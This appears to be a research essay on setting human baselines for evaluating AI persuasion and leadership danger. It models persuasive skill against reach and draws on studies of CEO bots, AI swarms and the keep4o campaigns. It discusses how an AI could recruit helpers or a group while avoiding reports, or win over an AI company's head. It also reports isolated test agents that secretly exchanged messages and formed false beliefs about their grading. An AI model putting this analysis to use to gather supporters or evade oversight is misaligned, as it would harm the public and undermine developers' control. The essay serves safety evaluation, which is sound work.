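*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) tested whether employees could tell their chief executive's answers from those of a bot imitating the executive. The company was a technology firm with 800 employees, and the researchers trained the bot on the chief executive's emails and Slack messages, according to the blog post *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking To Was Really A Bot?*. Employees correctly identified the bot's answers 59% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

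They also rated answers as less helpful when they believed AI had written them, whoever the real author was. A second study with a general audience found the same for answers labelled as AI. If an executive uses such a bot openly, employees may begin to discount messages that the executive really did write. Keeping the bot secret avoids the lower ratings until somebody finds out. However, employees may still follow an answer they think is unhelpful, particularly when it appears to come from the head of the company.

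*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explored how people might react to AI copies of their own managers. In six workshops, 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed short stories about workplaces with such clones. The results are therefore hopes and worries about imagined systems, but several bear directly on whether a clone could lead.

Participants expected to trust a clone somewhat because they trusted the real manager. One manager thought a clone would distort messages less than a human go-between, because it would speak as the leader rather than as a third person with their own views. The same manager imagined a clone meeting small groups before a general assembly to find out which issues mattered most. This is very close to what a hub does. Another manager would let staff ask her clone whether a decision was acceptable, and have it alert her when her own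 judgement was needed. If clones worked like this, they could reduce the control loss that Williamson described while keeping the leader's personal authority.

Participants also thought that this borrowed trust would fade. Some worried that they could not tell whether a message came from the manager or the clone. Several workers said they would take a clone in a one-to-one meeting as a sign that their work was unimportant, and one asked of a manager who never turned up, "why would I respect you?" A manager feared that staff would follow a clone's instructions and the real leader would later reverse them. A leader's closest followers seem to value the leader's time, which a clone can't give them. A clone may do better with the many employees who never had any of that time.

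### The campaigns for GPT-4o

The clearest example so far of separate relationships with an AI leading to group action is the "keep4o" protest of August 2025, which no AI planned. That month, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older and warmer model, from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o through private conversations, and some said losing it was like losing a friend. They protested online under the "keep4o" slogan, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

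OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign to keep it. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably still several hundred thousand people.

These users had never met, and they had no hub through which to learn what the others wanted. GPT-4o's retirement gave them all the same grievance on the same day, and public forums let them see how many others shared it. In Chwe's terms, the company's announcement and the forums created the common knowledge that their conversations with the model had not. Because of their attachment to GPT-4o, many of them had low thresholds for joining in.

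The campaigns are weak evidence about danger, because posting a complaint or cancelling a subscription takes little effort and the second campaign failed. But they do suggest that people who deal with an AI separately can still act together. An AI trying to bring this about might not have to organise its users itself. It could tell them where to find one another, or wait for an event that affected them all. Some users might also come to believe that the AI deserves defending. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to warmer versions of an AI became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

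### Swarms and false crowds

A hub tells people what others think, while a group of fake accounts can appear to show them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a warning by 22 researchers in *Science*, describes how AI could produce such false crowds. It defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their tone, and adapt as people respond. The agents need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

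Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same content on a schedule, which made them fairly easy to detect. The agents in a swarm could each write in the style of the community they had joined, post at irregular times, and promote a story in many places at once. To readers, this would look like independent people reaching the same conclusion. Schroeder and colleagues think this would be persuasive because people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence.

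In Granovetter's model, one fake participant might be enough to start a riot. His second crowd has a single real rioter, and adding a fake one would bring the visible total to two, after which everybody else would follow. Each convincing fake participant lowers everyone's threshold by one. Online support for a boycott or a rumour is easier to fake than a street riot, where people can count heads, and a false impression of support online might bring real people into the street.

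Much of this is forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the ways swarms could harm democracy "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms reward coordinated posting. Some parts of the threat already exist. AI has changed people's beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin network Pravda has also copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people read, apparently so that AI models would be trained on them. None of these cases is a full swarm, and none shows that a swarm would change an election.

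In the best-studied earlier operation, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large Twitter campaign in 2016. But 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to human operators being expensive and slow, limits that AI could remove. They also point out that the agency may have wanted to spread distrust as much as to change votes. Still, the case shows why the number of messages shouldn't be treated as reach. A swarm can produce millions of posts, but *N* stays small if most of them reach the same few people or nobody.

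Fake crowds might also become less effective over time. If people suspect that half of the supporters they see online are fake, someone who would have joined a movement after 100 others will wait until 200 appear. It would then be harder for real movements to grow and for an AI to assemble one. Schroeder and colleagues expect trust in online speech to fall as people realise how much of it is artificial, and think that some users will retreat to private groups or verified news outlets. They recommend that platforms continuously look for accounts that act together in statistically unusual ways, and that people be able to prove they are human without giving their names. Such proof would make it harder to fake a crowd, but many people lack the necessary documents, and attackers can take over verified accounts. It also wouldn't affect an AI that openly says it is an AI, talks to real people and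 truthfully tells them how many others have agreed.

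## Does comparison with a single human leader understate the danger?

An AI with 10,000 parallel sessions could hold about as many conversations in 14 minutes as a typical canvasser in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had held in an entire career. A canvasser holding 34 conversations a day would need 294 working days to talk to as many people as the AI did in those 14 minutes. If the AI were only as persuasive as the average canvasser, an evaluator who compared the two one conversation at a time would find them equal and miss this difference in reach, and the developer could truthfully say that the model persuades no better than a professional.

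Comparing a model with a single human leader understates the danger of harms that add up person by person, such as votes shifted or money lost to a scam. The comparison can also overstate the danger when the human is a poor substitute for the leaders people fear most. For example, a model that beats a canvasser in text chat has not shown that it could build a party or command an army. The size and direction of the error depend on which human the evaluator picks and what resources that human has.

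### Slowing the AI down

The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a debater's length and speed. Whether such limits make a contest fairer has also been debated in games, where a program may win by clicking faster than any person can. Canaan and Togelius (2019) reviewed such contests in *Leveling the Playing Field* and concluded that a completely fair contest between a person and a program is impossible.

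Cognitive science distinguishes competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows on a particular occasion and under its constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Firestone's argument that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. The slowed contest came closer to comparing competence because it removed the difference in length and speed. Its result suggests that the AI chooses its words about as well as a coached debater.

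A danger threshold concerns how a model performs in deployment, where developers do not normally delay its replies. A developer could add a delay as a safeguard, but the safety case would then rest on control, because an inability argument has to hold even with every restriction removed. The full-speed test is therefore the relevant one for risk, though the slowed test helps explain the AI's advantage.

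The delay also did not reduce the AI's reach (*N*). The 43 coached debaters held 1,081 conversations, about 25 each. The slowed AI held 1,396, and the delay would not have stopped it from holding them all at once. It matched the debaters in per-relationship skill (*p*) but could still have talked to far more people.

A short contest can also hide differences in stamina. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* advises researchers to plan for algorithms not tiring. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that their human persuaders became less effective over successive conversations, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the AI's lead. But the sessions took place in four-hour windows, much shorter than a campaign worker's week.

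### Leaders who already had reach

One argument that the comparison does not understate the danger is that the most harmful leaders in history did not work alone. They led parties, armies and states, so a baseline drawn from them already includes a reach of thousands or millions. Their followers also recruited others. A movement that starts with 8 people and doubles every year has 8,192 members after ten years, even if the founder never meets most of them. People persuaded by an AI could recruit others too, but a human leader can gain thousands of followers without talking to each one.

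Such leaders also had means of influence besides talking. According to *Levels of superpersuasion*, people often persuade one another by offering something in return, as an employer does with pay and status, and personality cults depended on distribution, with "a poster on every street corner". Rasputin's hold over the Russian imperial couple owed much to their belief that he could heal their son. A soldier may obey to avoid prison. If we attribute all of this influence to the leader's skill with words, we will overestimate how much influence a model with the same skill would have.

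AI systems may acquire some of these means. One has already hired shop staff with its owners' money, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI with more control over users' browsers could try to influence people by ordering them presents or blackmailing them. Force and physical presence are harder to acquire. An AI could get them through a human ally who already holds office, but it would first have to win over that ally.

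The audience also limits what reach can do. People may distrust a hub's reports about what others will do. They also return to their earlier views, although this is a weak defence of the canvasser comparison, because the human persuaders' effects faded at least as much as the AI's. Fading matters more in a comparison with an organisation, whose members see one another every week, may draw a salary, and could lose their friends by leaving.

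People can also refuse, and agreement to one request is weak evidence that they will agree to the next. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second petition study, conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, but raised the share who gave their charity earnings to the organisation behind the petition, instead of to another one, by only 6.1 points.

If the plan is criminal, some of those who refuse will report it. Suppose one in every thousand people approached does so. A human who approaches 8 people has a better than 99% chance of not being reported, while an AI that approaches 8,000 should expect 8 reports. A large *N* can therefore be a handicap for a secret plan, and multiplying a human's chances by the AI's reach would overstate the danger. The handicap largely disappears when the request is legal and ordinary, such as asking for a vote.

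### Five possible baselines

The human or human organisation used as a baseline must be strong enough that the model does no better, but too weak to cause the catastrophe. These requirements are in tension. An ordinary manager is far too weak to cause the catastrophe, but leading models already out-persuade ordinary people. A dictator backed by a state may well do at least as well as the model, but could cause the catastrophe.

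| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What it leaves out | Inability claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager with an ordinary span | Roughly 5 to 12 followers and one working week | Any larger audience | The model could not lead a small group of users into causing the catastrophe |
| One expert persuader | One listener, one request and one conversation | The number of conversations, long relationships and organising | The model could not talk a particular stranger into a particular act |
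| One leader with the same budget or hours | Money spent, or hours of conversation | With equal hours, the AI's parallel conversations; with equal money, whether a human could do the work in time | The model could not win over enough people for a given sum |
| A leader with staff | The size of the organisation and its aim | Differences in loyalty, secrecy and control loss | The model could not do more than an organisation of a size known to be too small |
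| A whole campaign or movement | The period and the result, such as votes gained | How much of the result came from the leader, and how much from money, office or events | The model could not change an outcome more than existing campaigns do |

Comparing humans and AI on equal resources works well in some fields. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI chooses research experiments, gave human experts the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI. In leadership, the result depends on which resource is made equal. If a human and an AI each get eight hours of conversation, they will talk to about the same number of people, and the comparison again depends only on *p*. If each gets the same amount of money, the AI can hold about 200 conversations for every one a canvasser holds, based on the canvassers' pay and GPT-6 Astra's prices.

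That ratio leaves out the cost of finding listeners. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, spent about $200 on social media advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which 5 cents paid for the AI. If a canvasser had to find listeners in the same way, the AI's advantage would fall from about 200 conversations to about 12 for the same money. An equal-budget baseline therefore needs to include the cost of finding listeners, or it will mostly measure the difference in wages.

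The same researchers also compared the chatbot with video advertising, which is closer to a whole campaign. They estimated that persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. The two were about equally persuasive in their experiments, so the difference came from the cost of reaching people and from assumptions about how much of each effect would last in real life. People skip or ignore real advertisements, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive outside the laboratory. The median answer was 14%. To be cautious, the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its whole effect.

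With the median answer instead, the advertisements would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot would. Advertisements are also easier to scale. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, whereas the researchers would have had to invite 130 million Americans to get about 1.1 million chatbot conversations.

Newer models make the chatbot compare more favorably. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. For an argument against a higher minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for AI and 5.9 for a video, with the video figure adjusted from an earlier study. The AI had more time with each person, since the videos lasted a minute at most.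 Even if the larger of these advantages, about 2.3 times, carried over to lasting effects, the chatbot's cost would fall only to about $21 to $32 per voter. Whether that beats an ordinary campaign depends almost entirely on which expert is right about real advertisements.

Comparing an AI with a human leader who has staff raises a different difficulty, because the leader can use the same AI as staff. A party official with 10,000 AI canvassers has human authority as well as the AI's reach. An evaluator worried about this case should run a human uplift study, comparing the official's results with and without the model. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes advice on running such studies.

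### The leaders who failed

Historians write far more about people who took power than about people who tried and failed. This bias matters less for the strictest kind of inability claim. Bonaparte's success alone refutes the claim that no human could take over a state by leading people, however many others failed.

But a safety case usually has to show that a catastrophe is improbable, and for that we need to know how often attempts succeed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that dictators' success was more than luck, because an open and calculated desire for power is rare in the population but much more common among dictators. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people with this desire are likely to succeed. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 100 million adults have it, and they produce five of the ten people who seize power over some period. Their chance of success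 is 1 in 2,000, compared with about 1 in 20 million for everyone else. The desire makes success about 10,000 times likelier, but almost everyone who has it still fails.

A chance of 1 in 2,000 is 0.05%, half of the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable limit. An AI that backed three such people would exceed the limit if their chances were independent. Their chances probably would not be independent, because one war or economic collapse would help or hinder all three, and the three might compete for the same office.

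*Levels of superpersuasion* takes the importance of circumstances further by mentioning Carl Jung's idea that Germans were already longing for someone like Hitler, which would mean that somebody else might have filled the role. On this view, a thousand copies of Mao in one country would still have had only one revolution to lead, so it would be a mistake to multiply a famous leader's skill by an AI's reach.

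The importance of circumstances can also make AI look more dangerous. If many of the people who failed were as able as those who succeeded, the successful ones succeeded partly because they were in the right place at the right time. An AI that talks to people in every country can be present at far more of these moments than any person, an advantage that a test of its skill would not detect.

### Average and exceptional leaders

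A human baseline can be based on typical or outstanding people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That suits its purpose of tracking how close AI is to human abilities in general, but it works less well for a danger threshold because the people who lead coups are not a representative sample. *TasteVal* instead used the best human attempt at each task.

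For short conversations, the choice seems to make little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation between persuaders in the same group was only about 0.7 points. They also calculated that a new persuader drawn from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI.

That calculation is weak evidence about very rare people, because it assumes that talent follows a bell curve and the ordinary panel members held only about eight conversations each. Even a tiny percentage can also amount to many people in a large population. The highest chance of out-persuading the AI, 0.09%, was for the laypeople who had finished in roughly the top tenth of a tournament. If that chance applied to the top tenth of a country with 50 million adults, about 4,500 people would out-persuade the AI.

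Leaders of teams differ much more. Weidmann and colleagues had 249 people each lead three followers through puzzles in which each member held different clues. They randomly assigned each leader to several teams to separate the leader's contribution from the followers'. Replacing an average leader with one a standard deviation better improved a team's results by about 0.65 standard deviations. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%.

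An evaluator who compares a model with "a human leader" on such a task could therefore get almost any answer by choosing which human to use. The task is also small and brief, and we can't learn much about the extremes from this sample. If leadership skill follows a bell curve, the best of 249 people should be nearly three standard deviations above average, and the best of a million nearly five. Nobody has tested whether the pattern continues that far, or whether skill at puzzles has much to do with leading a movement.

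These results suggest using different baselines for different activities. When the harm comes from many short conversations, the number of conversations affects the comparison much more than whether the human canvasser is average or excellent. When the harm comes from coordinating a team, the evaluator needs very good leaders in the sample, because how a model compares with the average leader may not show how it compares with the best.

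### Standards for a human baseline

Evaluators who test AI models for other dangerous abilities have begun to agree on what to report about the humans in a comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its rules on human baselines draw heavily on Wei and colleagues (2025), who found problems such as small samples and claims that a model was "above human average" without making clear which humans were meant.

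Under the standard, a developer states how many people took part, what qualified them and how the researchers recruited them. The developer also describes how much time participants had, what tools they could use and what reason they had to try hard. It gives the uncertainty in the human results and any differences between the human test and the AI's.

Hackenburg and colleagues follow these rules well. They describe each group's experience, pay, prizes and preparation, and they disclose that human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. One weakness is that fewer than 20 canvassers took part in each experiment, all from a single British firm. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose this kind of recruitment because it may bias the sample.

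A good baseline for conversation can be a poor one for leadership. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the test resemble a real attacker's conditions where possible. A person trying to organise a coup or a large fraud would have months, prepared material and accomplices, and would choose whom to approach. The canvassers had none of these advantages. A report on influence should therefore also state how many people the human and the model each dealt with, over what period, and with how much help.

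Mistakes in a human baseline can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Human participants who are bored or badly paid will do worse than they could, which exaggerates the danger. An evaluator who leaves out the number of conversations will understate it. The two mistakes could cancel out, but nobody could tell from the final score whether they had.

Some human baselines are impossible to collect. For example, researchers can't randomly assign people to lead political movements and record how many coups result. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers in this position to explain why there is no human comparison and to offer another way of interpreting the result. One option is to have a panel of experts agree in advance, over several rounds, on which scores would worry them. Comparing a new model with an older one is easier, but if each model only has to be about as safe as the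 last, small increases in danger can add up.

Developers have not consistently followed such rules even for biology, where evaluators agree more about what to measure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

### When one leader is enough

A single manager is a sound baseline when the model can influence about as many people as a manager can. A model that only 12 engineers can use, and that cannot message anyone else, has no advantage in reach. The evaluator should still compare it with a very good manager over months of work, since those engineers will use it every day.

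Comparison with a single human leader can also be enough when the danger comes from an AI influencing one powerful person. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects the heads of AI companies to be the first targets, because control of such a company would give an AI access to an enormous number of users and computers. To take control this way, the AI would need to persuade only one person, and its other conversations would add little to the danger. The right human for comparison would be a trusted adviser who has had that person's attention for years, not a canvasser or debater who talks to a stranger for 14 minutes.

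The single-leader baseline fails when a model is open to the public and the harm adds up over many separate conversations, because even a world-champion persuader can hold only one conversation at a time. A single persuader is also the wrong comparison for a harm that needs a disciplined organisation. In that case, the evaluator should compare the model with a leader who has staff.

Under Clymer and colleagues' method, a developer first asks whether any small part of the deployed system could cause a catastrophe by itself, then what the parts could do together. A contest between the model and one human persuader can help answer the first question, but answering the second requires a comparison with an organisation or campaign that reaches as many people as the model would.

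## How should a threshold combine skill with numbers?

Economists faced a version of this problem in explaining why some firms grow much larger than others. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, proposed that people differ in managerial talent and that the more talented end up controlling more workers and equipment. Jovanovic (1993), in *The Diversification of Production*, uses the same kind of model, in which a manager's talent multiplies what the workers and equipment would otherwise produce. A manager who is 10% more talented gets 10% more out of any firm, which is one extra unit in a firm that makes 10 and 1,000 in a firm that makes 10,000.

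Lucas's model has only one layer of management and treats all workers as identical, as Garicano (2023) points out. Sherwin Rosen tried to remove both limits in a 1982 paper, *Authority, Control and the Distribution of Earnings*. McLaughlin (2020), in *Sherwin Rosen*, gives Rosen's equation for the output of one team as

*X* = *g*(*r*) × θ(*rT*/*Q*) × *Q*.

Here *r* is the manager's talent, *T* is the manager's time, and *Q* is the team's labour, adjusted for the workers' quality. The term *g*(*r*) represents good decisions, which help everyone in the team, whatever its size. The term θ(*rT*/*Q*) represents personal supervision. It rises with the skilled attention each worker gets, but with diminishing returns, and it falls as the team grows because the manager's time is divided among more workers.

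Suppose *g*(*r*) equals *r* and θ is a square root. Doubling the team then raises output by only 41%, because each person gets half as much attention. A manager 10% more talented gets 15% more output from the same team. If managers can also choose how many people to hire at a given wage, the more talented one leads a team 33% larger and produces 33% more. Talent is magnified in a similar way in Rosen's earlier model of entertainers' incomes, where a performer twice as talented as another earns four times as much in one numerical example and sixteen times as much in the other.

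### What carries over to influence

In Rosen's equation, *Q* corresponds roughly to reach (*N*), and the two terms before it to per-relationship skill (*p*). A developer who adds instances of an AI increases *T* along with *Q*, which a human leader can't do. If *T* and *Q* both double, attention per person stays the same and output doubles.

Skill and reach also tend to grow together. Smeets, Warzynski and Waldman (2012), in *Performance, Career Dynamics, and Span of Control*, studied a large European manufacturer and found that managers with better performance ratings later gained more subordinates. The firm probably learned who was good and gave those managers more people. An AI's reach could grow in a similar way if people prefer the assistant that talks to them most skilfully. An evaluator who expects the next model to be more persuasive should not assume that its reach will stay the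 same.

These models also give a reason not to judge a leader's skill by the size of the result. Alder's *In the Wrong Hands* reports that two earlier studies of large American companies found their chief executives so similar in ability that swapping one for another would hardly change a company's value. Alder argues that those studies relied on special assumptions and that putting the wrong people in charge can be very costly. But if the finding is even partly right, someone who achieved a great deal with a large organisation may have been only slightly better than the next candidate.

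The economic models are less useful for describing harm because a firm can sell each unit it produces, while a harmful plan may need a minimum number of people to work at all. A plan that needs 50 people may achieve nothing with 49, and one that needs a single person gains little from extra helpers.

### Votes, one helper and a group of fifty

Suppose, for illustration, that each person approached has a 2% chance of doing what the influencer wants, and that their decisions are independent.

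An election depends on vote totals, so the natural measure is the expected number of people influenced, *N* × *p*. With 8,000 people and a *p* of 2%, that is 160. Halving *p* and doubling *N* leaves the total unchanged. If a study reports an average shift in attitude instead of *p*, multiplying it by *N* gives the total points shifted, which doesn't show how many people changed their vote.

A difference in skill that is too small to measure can still matter when a model talks with many people. If one model has a *p* of 2.0% and another has a *p* of 2.1%, the second influences 10,000 more people out of 10 million. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a test would need about 160,000 conversations with each model. Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders had 18,978 conversations in total.

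Other harms need only one well-placed helper, such as an employee with access to confidential files. If each person agrees to help with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* refuse is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of getting at least one helper is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 2%, this is 15% for 8 people, just over half for 35 and 87% for 100. A human with 8 contacts would need a *p* of about 22% to match an AI with 100 contacts and a *p* of 2%. *N* should include only people who could provide the help. If only 100 employees can open the files, talking to a million other people doesn't raise the chance of getting them.

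If a plan needs *k* people acting together, we need the chance of at least *k* successes. This is the sum, for every whole number *j* from *k* to *N*, of

C(*N*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *j*),

where C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *N*. The table compares the three harms at a *p* of 2%.

| People approached (*N*) | Expected number influenced | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 50 |
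|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 15% | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | Practically 0 |
| 2,000 | 40 | Practically 100% | 7% |
| 2,500 | 50 | Practically 100% | 52% |
| 3,000 | 60 | Practically 100% | 92% |

As skill or numbers increase, the chance of assembling 50 people stays close to zero at first and then rises steeply. Near the steep part, a little extra skill raises the chance a lot. With 2,000 people, raising *p* from 2% to 2.5% raises it from 7% to 52%.

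This calculation leaves out Granovetter's point that a person's willingness to join depends on who else has joined. It also counts recruits regardless of whether they can work together. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) separate competence from coordination in a model of firms. Competence raises output by the same proportion at every size, while coordination determines how output changes as the firm grows. In their worked example, output per worker is highest with 6 workers when the coordination score is 0.75, and with about 57 when it is 0.97. More competence doesn't change either of these firm sizes. By analogy, a very persuasive AI might recruit 50 people and be unable to organise them. Imas and colleagues think current AI models still coordinate fairly poorly.

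### If skill changes as reach grows

The formulas so far use the same *p* for 8 people and for 3,000. A human's *p* probably falls as the number of people grows, so the formulas should use *p*(*N*), the influencer's skill when dealing with *N* people.

One possible form for *p*(*N*) comes from Farach's model of management, in which each worker's contribution shrinks by a factor of 1 + *cn*, where *n* is the size of the team and *c* is each worker's share of the manager's time. If influence weakened in the same way, *p*(*N*) would be *p*₀/(1 + *cN*), where *p*₀ is the skill measured with one person at a time. If *p*₀ were 2% and each person took half an hour of a 40-hour week, *c* would be 1/80. The leader would then influence an average of 0.8 people out of 80, and about 1.5 out of 800. The average could never exceed *p*₀/*c*, which is 1.6.

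An AI with a *c* one thousandth as large would influence about 145 of 8,000 people, and its limit would be 1,600. These figures are illustrative. Farach assumed the formula for teams at work and capped their size at 1/*c*. Nobody has tested whether the formula describes persuasion.

Attention may also have a minimum useful amount. Jovanovic assumes that a very small share of a manager's time achieves disproportionately little, because otherwise it would always be better to spread the time over more products. Suppose that talking to people for 15 minutes persuades 2% of them and talking for 5 minutes persuades nobody. Someone with 40 hours would then persuade 3.2 people on average by talking to 160 for 15 minutes each, but nobody by talking to 480 for 5 minutes each. An AI could talk to all 480 for 15 minutes each.

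More reach adds to the total as long as doubling *N* cuts *p* by less than half, so an evaluator can check this without knowing the exact shape of *p*(*N*). The total could even grow faster than *N*, since an AI that compares results across many conversations may learn what works. The evaluator should measure *p* while the model is handling about as many relationships as it would in deployment, with the same memory and planning, because a test with one participant at a time measures only *p*₀.

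### If people respond alike

The 87% chance of getting at least one helper from 100 people assumes that each person decides independently. At the opposite extreme, an approach works either on everyone or on nobody. If it has a 2% chance of working, the chance of getting a helper is 2% whether the AI tries it on 8 people or 8 million.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that people are open to a particular approach. If they are, each has a 10% chance of agreeing; if they aren't, nobody agrees. The average *p* is still 2%, but the results are very different.

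| Outcome | If people decide independently | If they share the one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 8 people agrees | 15% | 11% |
| At least 1 of 100 agrees | 87% | 20% |
| At least 50 of 1,000 agree | Practically 0 | 20% |
| Expected number out of 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

Correlation between people makes finding at least one helper less likely and gathering a large group more likely, at least when *N* would otherwise be too small. So treating people as independent is cautious for a theft that needs one insider, but it could badly understate the danger of a plan that needs many people.

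AI influence could be correlated because instances share weights and often instructions. They may all use the same argument, and one news story could make everybody suspicious of that argument at once. Instances can also share mistakes. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages and formed false beliefs about how they would be graded.

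An AI that varies its approach is less exposed to this problem. In the one-in-five example, dividing 100 people among ten unrelated approaches would raise the chance of at least one agreement from 20% to 75%. Evaluators should therefore let a model vary its approach in tests, and measure the spread of the results as well as their average. With independent decisions and a *p* of 2%, most groups of 100 participants would have between 0 and 5 agreements, whereas in the one-in-five example about four groups in five would have none and the others would have about 10.

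### If someone reports the approach

The formula for one helper also assumes that nobody raises the alarm.

Suppose each person agrees with chance *p*, reports the approach with chance *q*, and otherwise refuses quietly. Suppose also that a single report stops the plan. The chance that nobody reports is (1 − *q*)^*N*. This includes cases in which nobody agrees either, which have a chance of (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*. Subtracting them gives the chance of at least one agreement and no report:

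(1 − *q*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*.

With an illustrative *p* of 2% and *q* of 1%, the result is 14% for 8 people, peaks near 39% at about 54, then falls to 32% at 100 and 0.7% at 500. This toy model shows why danger need not rise steadily with reach. It is not advice on how many people to approach, since its inputs are invented and real reports may come too late or go unread.

The height of the peak depends mainly on the ratio of *p* to *q*. If both were ten times smaller, the peak would still be about 39%, but at about 549 people. If *p* stayed at 2% and only one person in 1,000 reported, the peak would be 82%, at about 151 people. Making it easier and safer to report an AI's request could therefore reduce the danger considerably, even if the AI remained just as persuasive.

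Reporting is a much greater obstacle for a large secret group. With a *p* of 2% and one person in 1,000 reporting, the chance of getting 50 agreements and no report stays below 5% at any *N*.

A developer can't treat the fall in danger beyond 54 people as protection, because an inability argument assumes that the model tries as hard as it can, and a model with access to a million people can choose to approach only a few. As *access* grows, the danger in this example rises to 39% and stays there. It could be higher if the model approaches people one at a time and stops at the first agreement. A cautious evaluator can use *p*/(*p* + *q*), the chance that an agreement comes before a report if there is no limit on *N*, which is 67% in this example.

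### If the effect fades

A person who agreed last month may no longer agree today. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared after five to ten months. A plan that needs 50 people at the same time therefore depends on how quickly they change their minds, as well as how many the AI persuades.

Suppose an AI approaches 1,000 new people every week, wins over 2% of them, and keeps a share *s* of its existing supporters each week. Its number of supporters approaches 20/(1 − *s*). If 90% remain each week, it approaches 200 and passes 50 in the third week. If only half remain, it never gets above 40 on average. Counting everyone who had ever agreed would give 1,000 people after 50 weeks and greatly overstate the AI's danger for this purpose.

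The AI could use some of its conversations to keep existing supporters instead of finding new ones. Suppose it has 10,000 conversations, each with a 2% chance of winning someone over. If it talks once to each of 10,000 people, it wins over 200 on average. If it talks ten times to each of 1,000 people, and the chances are independent, it wins over about 183. Repeated contact therefore does slightly worse unless it builds trust or keeps support from fading, and it could do much worse if people who have refused once keep refusing.

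### Four rules for three models

A regulator or developer could set a limit on skill, on reach, or on skill multiplied by reach. Or it could draw a separate curve for each harm, showing how much reach is acceptable at each level of skill.

To compare these rules, we need to decide how much danger is too much. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Under that limit, if getting a helper, or a group of 50, would lead to catastrophe 1% of the time, the chance of getting them must stay below 10%. For the election, suppose changing 1,000 votes would be serious.

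The next table shows three imaginary models with illustrative numbers. The adviser talks with ten senior officials, the debate coach with 1,000 students and the public assistant with 2 million people. People are much less willing to take a serious risk than to change their vote, so each model has two values of *p*.

| Model | *N* | *p* for a vote | *p* for a serious risk | Votes changed | Chance of a helper |
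|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 10 | 30% | 3% | 3 | 26% |
| Debate coach | 1,000 | 20% | 1 in a million | 200 | 0.1% |
| Public assistant | 2,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 2,000 | 0.02% |

None of them has a realistic chance of assembling 50 people for something risky. The adviser is too dangerous because it may well find a helper, and the public assistant is too dangerous because it changes too many votes. The debate coach is within every limit.

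A cap on skill works only among models that reach about the same number of people. With a limit of 25% on the *p* for votes, the adviser fails and the debate coach passes, but the public assistant also passes when it should fail. To fail the public assistant, the limit would have to be below 0.1%, and the debate coach would then fail too. Capping the *p* for serious risks causes the same problem, because the public assistant's *p* is again the lowest.

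Capping reach at a million people excludes the public assistant but allows the adviser. No cap can exclude the adviser and allow the debate coach, because the coach reaches 100 times as many people. But reach is easier to measure than skill, and a low enough cap can rule out some harms with certainty. For example, a model that can influence only 49 people, who recruit nobody else, can't assemble a group of 50, however persuasive it is.

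A threshold could cap the product *N* × *p*. This is the right measure for votes, and a limit of 1,000 correctly excludes the public assistant and allows the debate coach. But it also allows the adviser, whose product is only 3, and any limit low enough to exclude the adviser would also exclude the debate coach. Using the *p* for serious risks instead identifies the adviser but gives the public assistant a lower product than the debate coach.

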